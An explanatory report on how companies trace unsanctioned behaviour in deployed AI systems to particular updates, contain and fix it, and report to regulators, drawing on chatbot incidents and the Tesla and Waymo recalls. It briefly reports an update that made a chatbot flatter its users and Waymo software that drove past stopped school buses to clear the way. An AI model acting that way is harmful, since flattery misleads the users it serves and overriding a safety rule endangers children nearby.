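# How unsanctioned behaviour in deployed AI systems is traced to an update, reported and explained to regulators

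## What an update can change and how an incident is investigated

Companies that run AI systems keep changing them after release, and these updates sometimes cause unsanctioned behaviour. For example, a chatbot may start to flatter its users, or a car may brake hard for an obstacle that is not there. Behaviour is unsanctioned if neither the system's developer nor its customer approved it, whether or not it does harm. An update is any change to a system already in use, including small changes that companies do not announce. When unsanctioned behaviour follows an update, the company has to find the change responsible, fix it and, in some industries, explain the behaviour to a government. The investigation usually starts with a few complaints and a long list of recent changes.

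### Where a change can enter

Most of the chatbot cases involve large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An update can change such a system in four places.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers do this for ChatGPT. They take a base model, train it further on examples of ideal answers, and then train it to favour the kinds of answer that several reward signals score highly. New weights can change the model's answer to the same question even when its instructions and servers stay the same.

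The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Adding one sentence to it can change every answer without changing the model's weights. In May 2025, an edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use this example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to show how instructions alone can cause an incident.

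The product layer is the code and settings between the user and the model, such as defaults and the handling of memory. The system prompt also belongs to this layer, but it is treated separately because it is ordinary prose that a company can edit without touching any code. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in its programming tool Claude Code, so that the model spent less time on a problem before answering. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, customers who used the same models directly through the company's programming interface were unaffected.

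The last component is the serving infrastructure, which consists of the hardware, compilers and routing that run the model and return its output. A fault here can produce wrong text even when the weights and the prompt are correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a faulty server setting in August 2025 that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to English questions. Driving software can be divided into the same components, though it usually has no system prompt.

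Nobody has good figures on how often each of the four is to blame. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) argues that most failures begin in the systems around the model, but offers no data. The closest available data are in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It attributed 27.2% of severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, and the rest to customers' misuse and operating errors. These figures are weak support for Vardhan's argument, because only 14.5% of the severe incidents involved bad output (the others were slowdowns, outages and failed deployments) and the classification has no category for models made worse by their own training.

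### Why ordinary debugging only partly carries over

In conventional debugging, a programmer reproduces a fault by repeating the same input, then narrows the search to a single line of code. Much of this also works for AI systems, since they have version histories and change logs, and a bug in the product layer is in a particular line. Faults in the rest of the system are harder to trace this way.

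A language model's output is partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Engineers can instead have the software always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, but even this does not guarantee the same text twice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In BF16, a common low-precision number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The variation disappeared in the more precise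 FP32 format.

Other customers' requests can also affect an answer. Servers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the make-up of a batch can change the order of the arithmetic for every request in it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration with one fixed prompt. In a batch of eight, the output differed from the original starting at the 58th token, while three larger batches reproduced the original exactly. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is.

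An investigator therefore cannot infer a fault from two different answers to the same question, or rule one out from a single good answer. If a fault appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 1% of answers, that chance is about 37% after 100 tries, and it takes roughly 300 tries to reduce it to 5%.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) contrasts the static rules of traditional software with behaviour that a system has learned. A model's tendency to flatter people, for example, emerges from millions of small adjustments, so investigators cannot trace it to a line of code. The methods for explaining what a model has learned are also limited.

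Testing also needs an oracle, a means of telling a pass from a failure. For a payroll program, the oracle is the correct sum. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that software built on language models usually lacks labelled right answers, and that many different responses to one input may be acceptable. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that it depends on the spread of answers over many runs. They add that the field has no accepted measure of when a set of tests covers enough. A system can therefore pass every test its developer has and still be released with a behaviour that none of them checks for.

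### The basic tests

An evaluation is a fixed set of tests that scores a model or system, usually before release. It is easy to repeat, which makes it good for comparing versions, but it measures only what its designers thought of. In an A/B test, the operator gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment makes the results strong evidence that the version caused the difference, but only for what the operator measured. OpenAI's A/B tests, for instance, count thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but people may well like a change that is bad for them.

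A staged release, also called canarying, sends an update to a small share of users or machines before the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the trial runs for a limited time and that engineers assess how the change performed before deciding whether to go on. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. In an ablation, an engineer removes one component or instruction at a time and measures the effect of each removal. Anthropic did this to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, using a wider set of evaluations than before release, and found that an instruction to keep answers short had lowered the score on one of them by about 3%.

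### The steps of an investigation

An investigation starts with detection, which relies on people more for AI systems than for other software. Chen and colleagues found that engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Part of the gap exists because nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview. But monitors also mostly check for errors and delays, so they can miss a bad answer that is fluent and arrives on time. Detection shows roughly when the problem began and who is affected, which narrows the list of changes that could have caused it.

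Containment limits the harm before anyone knows the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI first edited the system prompt to restrain a flattering version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and then spent about 24 hours rolling the model back. Days later it could offer only an "early assessment" of what had gone wrong. This order is normal. Microsoft's engineers rolled something back in 15.2% of severe incidents and changed code in only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused about a fifth of those incidents. Containment lets investigators compare the system's behaviour before and after, but it can destroy evidence if the operator fails to keep the faulty version and its logs.

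Reproduction means making the behaviour happen again on purpose, under known conditions. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator needs for this: the complete inputs, the exact version of the model and system, and runtime settings such as the random seed. A successful reproduction shows which conditions trigger the behaviour, but first attempts often fail. One of the Claude faults of 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on what the machine had computed just before and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, one of the models suspected of having it, but withdrew the change there anyway as a sensible precaution. It therefore remains unclear whether that model ever had the fault.

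To attribute the behaviour to a particular change, investigators compare complaint dates with release dates, compare affected users with unaffected ones, and switch suspect changes on and off one at a time. Chen and colleagues observe that strange output can come from worn hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or a customer's misuse, so the symptom alone seldom identifies the cause.

If the behaviour stops after a rollback, something in the withdrawn version contributed to it. But OpenAI describes its updates as many minor adjustments, tested separately and then combined. A rollback removes them all at once, so it cannot show which adjustment was responsible, or whether two that were harmless separately caused the behaviour together. Even if investigators trace the behaviour to a single change, such as a reward signal, they still have to explain how that change produced it.

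A root cause is usually defined as the change or condition without which the behaviour would not have occurred. This definition is harder to apply when two changes contributed. If both were necessary, there are two root causes. If either was sufficient alone, the behaviour persists when only one is removed, so an engineer who ablates one change at a time will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

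A remedy, unlike containment, is meant to fix the cause. It may involve correcting a line of code, deleting an instruction, or retraining without the reward signal that led to the behaviour. It also tests whether investigators identified the right cause. If they did, the behaviour should disappear while the rest of the update stays in place.

To check that the remedy worked, investigators repeat the reproduction and then monitor live use. Anthropic's public log of the 2025 incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the fixes were in place and being monitored on 12 September and that the incident was closed on 17 September. A lull in complaints is poor evidence by itself, for the same arithmetical reason that a hundred good answers are. The broken version must also fail the evaluation used for the check. Anthropic's existing evaluations had missed the 2025 faults, so it built new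 ones that could distinguish a working system from a broken one.

### Who holds the evidence

These cases involve four parties. The developer builds the model or system, and the operator runs it for users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's Claude also reaches customers through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A business customer builds the system into its own work or products. The regulator is the public authority with power over the product and may demand a report within a fixed time. Each party usually holds a different part of the record, though contracts and laws affect who holds which part.

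| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training records, model versions, change logs, evaluation results | Conversations on other firms' platforms |
| Operator | Users' inputs and the outputs, system prompts, settings, release dates | Training records, where another firm built the model |
| Business customer | Its own prompts and outputs, account settings, complaints from its staff | Dates and contents of the developer's changes |
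| Regulator | Filed reports, public complaints, answers to its own questions | Direct access to logs and models |

Even the party with the logs may be unable to use them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies ordinarily kept neither. Logs may therefore be deleted before a slow investigation is finished. Anthropic's privacy controls also restrict when its engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls protect users, but they slowed the company's search in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report based on workshops and a literature review, describes the same difficulty across the industry: companies scatter their logs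 over many machines, each party has partial information, and privacy law or contracts can block sharing.

### How the cases were chosen

The car and chatbot cases below were included only if the change and the behaviour were both documented and there was a primary account, either the operator's own report or a regulator's file. Cases where the operator's account is the only one are identified.

These conditions favour firms that publish. Participants in the workshops behind the US government report complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Ezell and colleagues explain that public databases draw on press reports and voluntary submissions and rarely contain logs, so they do little to correct this. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore appear often in part because they wrote about their failures, and a company's absence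 does not show that it had none. The sample probably also leans towards solved cases, since a firm that never found the cause has little to publish. It can show how investigations proceed, but not how often updates go wrong or which company's go wrong most.

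## Tesla in October 2021: false emergency braking after an overnight update

In October 2021 Tesla sent a faulty update to fewer than 12,000 of its cars, and some of them began braking when no collision was imminent. Tesla found the cause on the day the first complaints arrived. US safety law also required it to explain the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The account of the cause is Tesla's own and comes from that explanation, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

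### How the fault arose

The fault affected forward-collision warning, which alerts the driver when the car's software predicts a crash, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes. Both depended on neural networks that detected other vehicles and their speed in video from the car's cameras.

The update was version 2021.36.5.2 of the car's firmware, its built-in software. The fault occurred when a parked car woke from Sentry Mode, in which it monitors its surroundings, or Summon Standby Mode, in which it is ready to drive itself to its owner on command. One of two onboard chips sleeps in these modes to save power. With the new release, the chips could lose communication as the car woke. The video networks then ran less consistently than they should have, so the software sometimes assigned a negative velocity to another vehicle. Tesla did not define the term, but it probably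 means that a car driving ahead seemed to be moving backwards towards the Tesla. The software then issued a warning or braked, as it would for a real obstacle.

In this case, a learned component gave the wrong output because of a fault in the system that ran it, comparable to a fault in a chatbot's serving infrastructure. Tesla fixed the fault by restoring communication between the chips, and did not mention retraining the networks in its report.

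The main danger was that a following driver might not stop in time. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The car sounded a chime and displayed a message when it braked falsely, which probably helped owners describe the problem.

### From release to fix

Tesla released the update late on Saturday 23 October to owners with early access to Full Self-Driving Beta. Despite its name, this was a driver-assistance system that required constant attention. Limiting the update to this group made it in effect a staged release, though the testers were customers on public roads.

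Complaints began the next morning. Within hours, before it knew the cause, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it disabled the two safety features, restored an earlier software version, or did both. Disabling emergency braking stopped the false alarms but left the cars unable to brake by themselves in a real emergency. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the rollback on Twitter that day and wrote that such issues were "to be expected with beta software" (Claims Journal, 2021).

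By Sunday evening the engineers had "deterministically reproduced the condition", meaning they could trigger the fault at will. They had also identified the root cause and written a corrected release, 2021.36.5.3. Other staff tested the release overnight and could not produce the fault. This was strong evidence that the correction worked, because the engineers already knew how to trigger the fault in the old version.

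On Monday morning Tesla began sending out the fix and turned the two features back on in each car that installed it. On Tuesday 26 October the company decided the fault required a recall, and on Friday 29 October it filed its report with NHTSA. The report covered 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the fix.

In an amended report of 22 December, Tesla raised the total to 11,728 cars without explaining the difference, and said all of them had received the fix by 12 November. It also disclosed 39 customer reports from 24 and 25 October that were, or might have been, about this fault. Every car in the recall had run the faulty software, so at most about one owner in 300 had complained. These few complaints were enough to reveal the problem because they all came just after a release and described the same malfunction.

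Neither version of the report identifies the code change that broke the communication, explains why Tesla's pre-release tests missed it, or estimates how often the cars braked falsely. NHTSA's form has fields for the defect, its cause and a chronology, but none for how the defect got past testing.

### The recall procedure

A safety recall is the formal US procedure by which a manufacturer reports and remedies a safety defect. Federal law defines a defect to include faults in a vehicle's performance as well as broken parts. A defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A crash isn't required, and in Tesla's case the increased risk of a rear-end collision was enough. The law also covers software, since NHTSA treats driver-assistance and automated driving systems as "motor vehicle equipment".

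*Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to report within five working days of determining that a defect is safety-related. NHTSA counts the five days from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, so a company cannot gain time by postponing its decision. Tesla filed its report on 29 October, meeting the deadline by either count. The report was due that day if the five days ran from Sunday, when the engineers found the cause, and on 2 November if they ran from Tuesday's decision.

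The first report must at least identify the manufacturer and the vehicles and describe the defect. The manufacturer can supply the rest as it becomes available, including the number of vehicles, the estimated share with the defect, a chronology of the events that led to the decision, and the plan for a remedy. The chronology must also summarise complaints and warranty claims, and Tesla added that summary in December.

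Manufacturers also have to inform dealers and owners. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct False FCWs or AEBs* (2021), a bulletin dated 1 November, told service centres to check each car's firmware and replace it if it was the faulty version. Tesla planned to post letters to owners on 28 December, about two months after nearly all the cars had been fixed.

### Why a remote fix still needs a recall

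Delays like this make the procedure look pointless to some people. Electrek's *Tesla ‘recalls’ 11,704 vehicles* (2021) put "recall" in quotation marks and pointed out that no car had physically gone back to Tesla. In law, however, a recall consists of the notice and the remedy, whether the remedy arrives in a workshop or over the air (by wireless download).

On 12 October, eleven days before the faulty release, NHTSA (2021) had written to Tesla that a manufacturer that uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice on time. The letter concerned an earlier update, sent out in late September, that helped cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. Tesla had not filed a recall for it. In August the agency had opened an investigation into Teslas that crashed into stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's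 main driver-assistance system.

The agency asked whether Tesla would file a recall for the emergency-light update and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. It also asked when Tesla had released each version, which incidents had prompted the update, and whether the update would have changed the outcome of the crashes under investigation. If Tesla did not answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day.

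NHTSA's rule requires a recall for a safety improvement only if the older software was defective, and the company and the regulator can disagree about whether it was. In its letter, NHTSA did not declare the emergency-light problem a defect. It was much harder to dispute that the false braking came from a defect, because the cars had worked properly before the update and malfunctioned after it.

Tesla described its decision to recall the cars as voluntary. It made the decision two weeks after the letter, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) described escalating tensions between the company and the agency at the time. The letter may well have influenced Tesla, but the recall report does not mention it.

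Requiring a recall also has practical advantages. If Tesla had fixed the cars without filing anything, the public would have had no official record of the cause or of how many cars still lacked the fix. A recall obliges the manufacturer to follow up on the last few vehicles, such as the 17 that had not been updated by 29 October. NHTSA has since used the same procedure for driverless cars, including Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses.

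### The separate duty to report crashes

Recall law depends on the manufacturer recognising a defect. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required certain companies to report individual crashes, whether or not they think a defect was involved. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. In 2026 it named 106 companies.

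The order distinguishes two kinds of system. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged in driving. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. For either kind, a crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

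| Report due | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Within five calendar days | Crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed away |
| By the 15th of the next month | None | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |

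The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified allegation in the press or from a customer counts as notice. Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days.

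The 2025 version of the order also dropped the duty to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle had to be towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that regulators needed more data on these systems. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* confirmed that the order would stay unchanged for the time being and that the agency planned to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

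Tesla's braking fault would not have triggered a crash report under the current order, because nobody knew of any crash. Even if a following car had hit a Tesla, the crash would have been reportable only if a Level 2 system had been engaged and the consequences had been serious enough. Automatic emergency braking alone is not Level 2, because it does not steer. The recall report is more useful than the crash report for a fault that people notice before it hurts anyone.

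The published crash data are also of limited help in tracing a behaviour to an update. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the version of the automation system and the written account of the crash. Without these two, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a group of crashes followed a particular release. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that manufacturers whose cars transmit little data may never hear about some crashes, and that companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive. A company may therefore report more crashes because it has better data or more cars on the road.

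### Why this fault was easy to trace

Tesla had very few possible causes to consider. The trouble started within hours of a single release, and the company's records showed which cars had installed it. Tesla both developed the software and ran the update system, so it did not need another firm's logs to match the affected cars to the release. It could also change the software on the affected cars remotely while the investigation continued.

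The malfunction was also easy to recognise. Drivers and engineers could agree that a car should not brake hard when no collision was coming, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is too flattering. Most importantly, the engineers could trigger the fault at will, so they could check whether it was gone by recreating the conditions that had produced it. A rare, random fault in a chatbot can require hundreds of tries without a failure to check the same thing.

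Some of Tesla's later driver-assistance recalls concerned the design of the systems rather than a faulty release. Recall 22V-037, in early 2022, covered a feature released in October 2020 that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had designed this behaviour deliberately, so there was no hidden cause to find. Two larger recalls in 2023 concerned the systems' general design. Recall 23V-085 covered how Full Self-Driving Beta behaved at intersections and in other traffic situations, and 23V-838 covered whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

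## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2025, some of them drove past school buses that had stopped for children. A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign when children get on or off, and every state requires drivers to stop for it. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release, corrected it and filed a recall. But its cars kept passing stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked.

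Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the same form that Tesla filed in 2021. This time there are also records from Austin's school buses, which carry cameras that film passing cars, and from two federal agencies, which have published parts of their files.

### How two acceptable components combined

The recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system, which included features that kept a car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. These features are useful because a robotaxi that blocks a city bus in a narrow street should move. Traffic rules can also conflict, so a car needs a way to choose between them. In WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The car should not cross a double yellow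 line, but it should not obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now cross the line.

Another part of the system predicted what other road users were about to do. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for making these predictions, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. By the company's account, the behaviour then arose as follows:

1. A car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its signals on, as it should.
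2. The new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature responded by moving the car on, to clear the way.
4. The car passed the bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Earlier software had contained the feature without this result, presumably because the old prediction method rarely if ever mistook a waiting car for an obstruction. Waymo did not explain what the new method got wrong. It may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away, so that a car waiting nearby seemed to be blocking it, but this is a guess. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty and gave its account under the description of the defect.

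Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The old software must have lacked that rule or applied it unreliably, so the behaviour had three root causes: the feature, the new predictions and the missing or unreliable rule. Restoring the old prediction method should also have stopped the behaviour, but Waymo did not report doing so. The rule was arguably the better fix because it also covers prediction errors that nobody has found yet, but it works only when the software recognises that the bus's signals are on.

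Separate tests of the two components could easily have missed the fault. The new version could pass both a test of whether the feature makes the car clear the way for a bus and a test of how accurate the predictions are across many kinds of traffic. To catch the problem, Waymo would have had to test the complete system in front of a stopped school bus for long enough for the car to move. Waymo does not say in its report whether it ran such a test before the release.

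### From the release to the recall

| Date | Event | Days from first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release | 33 before |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly | About 7 before |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in | 0 |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a correction | 9 to 38 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule | 38 |
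| 5 November | Deployment begins | 44 |
| 17 November | Deployment ends | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 8 or 10 December | Waymo files its report | 77 or 79 |

Tesla's engineers found the fault in their cars in a day, while Waymo's took weeks. Tesla's drivers felt the car brake and complained, but an empty robotaxi has no passenger to report a problem. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. Its engineers found the behaviour while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. Because these events were rare, the rise took time to stand out.

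Waymo kept its cars running near school buses during this work, but it handled a later problem more cautiously. In the spring of 2026, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways near Phoenix and San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. The fault was partly of the same kind as the school bus one, because the software sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the construction zone.

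The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned them all and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. The citations were for events between 25 September and 14 November. The last event happened while Waymo was deploying the correction, so the car involved may not yet have received it.

Waymo probably met the five-day reporting deadline, counting from the Safety Board's decision on 2 December. The posted report is dated 10 December, the sixth working day after the decision, but a copy of NHTSA's listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), gives the date of receipt as 8 December, the fourth working day. For the construction-zone recall, the listing in *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) gives 13 June, but NHTSA posted versions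 of the report dated 17 June and 2 July, so the date printed on a report can be later than the first submission.

NHTSA can also start the reporting deadline from the day a company should have known of a defect. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and its committee approved a hotfix more than five weeks before the report. In Waymo's favour, the committee only began to analyse the comparative safety risk on 30 October, and a recall is required only if the risk is unreasonable.

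### What outsiders recorded

The first public evidence was a video from Atlanta that the television station WXIA aired in September, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The video led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

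NHTSA dated the Atlanta event to 22 September, the day of the first known event in Waymo's chronology, but the descriptions differ. Waymo wrote that its own monitoring had found a car that slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded. There may have been two events that day, or one that the parties described differently. If there were two, Waymo's chronology omitted the one that set off the federal investigation. EVMagz reported another explanation from Waymo for the Atlanta event, that the bus's position as a partial obstruction contributed to it.

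The Austin school district collected many more cases. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a 20 November letter from the district's lawyers, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

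Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. That was premature, because the deployment began on 5 November and took until the 17th, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old software. An incident on 1 December was stronger evidence, because every affected car had the correction by then. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it.

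The 19 violations and Waymo's 12 citations are counts of different things. The district counted every violation its cameras recorded, while Waymo counted only citations, from any city, that it had linked to this one fault. Some of the district's cases may have had another cause or may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew of.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on 24 November, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, Tanya Topka (2025), asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at the times given in the district's letter. She also asked whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. The filed chronology mentions neither this email nor the federal investigation, so it does not show how much they influenced the decision. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall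 to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo announced the recall on the evening of 5 December, said its recent fixes were sufficient, and refused to suspend service around schools.

NHTSA meanwhile demanded far more detail than a recall report contains. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, gave Waymo until 20 January to supply, among other things:

- the software version in the car at the time of each incident,
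- every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason for it,
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus,
- video of each incident, and of any help the car received from a remote worker,
- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each possible violation, with views of the system's perception and planning if the video was not enough.

An incomplete answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. With a complete answer, an investigator could sort the incidents by software version and look for separate causes. The recall report gave only a single cause and a total.

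### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed what happened next.

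The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose workers advise the cars from a distance. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

To a bystander, this would look exactly like the fault in the recall, because in both cases a car stops for a school bus and then leaves too early. But the recalled software prioritised clearing the way over waiting, while in January the software had been wrongly told that the bus's signals were off. Waymo's new rule of precedence could not prevent that, because it applies only when the software treats the signals as on.

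The NTSB's account is preliminary and leaves the probable cause open, although School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) treated the matter as settled. The worker's answer, the software's failure to settle the question without help, and a design that let the car proceed after a single reply were probably all necessary for the violation. What the worker could see on the screen and how much time there was to look would also matter. In December, NHTSA had asked what criteria a remote worker or the software used to let a car proceed, and how Waymo designed the interface.

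By then Waymo was examining how its cars recognise a bus's lights. It tested its software on Austin school buses in December 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). In February, after the incidents were raised at a Senate hearing, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo was evaluating each one, had already put some fixes into its software, and was working with the district to "collect data on different lighting patterns" (The Verge, 2026). The recall report had not mentioned any difficulty in recognising lights.

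### The recall query of November 2026

The Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises an article in The Verge, reports that at least four of these incidents happened after the software update. In one, on 19 January, a car drove past a bus while children waited to cross.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, which checks whether a recall has solved the problem. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts this at nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. NHTSA intends to assess the remedy and determine what caused the incidents that occurred after it, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*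 (Claims Journal, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the document that opened NHTSA's query. In that document, NHTSA described "a large number of reported incidents" and dated "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the software fix. NHTSA kept the total confidential. The document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district, but it is unclear how these relate to the district's own, longer list. As of mid-November 2026, the query had produced no finding. It could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

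Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is hard to evaluate, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that follows up, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. If the cars did improve in March, they did so four months after the November correction and after the further fixes that Peña had described, so the improvement would be due to the later work. The reply is therefore a better defence of Waymo's current software than of the remedy in the recall.

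### Why the remedy was hard to verify

NHTSA's "majority" of incidents after the repair could mean that the repair failed, depending on the period NHTSA counted. About nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and another 50 weeks passed before the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole time, most could fall after the repair even if the weekly number had dropped by as much as four fifths. If it stopped counting around 20 January, when Waymo's answers were due, the periods before and after the end of the repair were about equally long, and a majority after it would mean that the weekly number had not dropped.

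A raw count also leaves out how often the cars met a school bus. In a January 2026 statement reproduced by Education Week (2026), Peña said this happened thousands of times a week across the country. A fault that shows up a few times a week is therefore rare per encounter. If a fault caused a violation in one encounter out of 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. A test with a few parked buses would fall far short of that number. The fleet could reach it in a week or two of normal service, but Waymo would have that chance of noticing the fault only if somebody reviewed every encounter, including those that no bus camera filmed.

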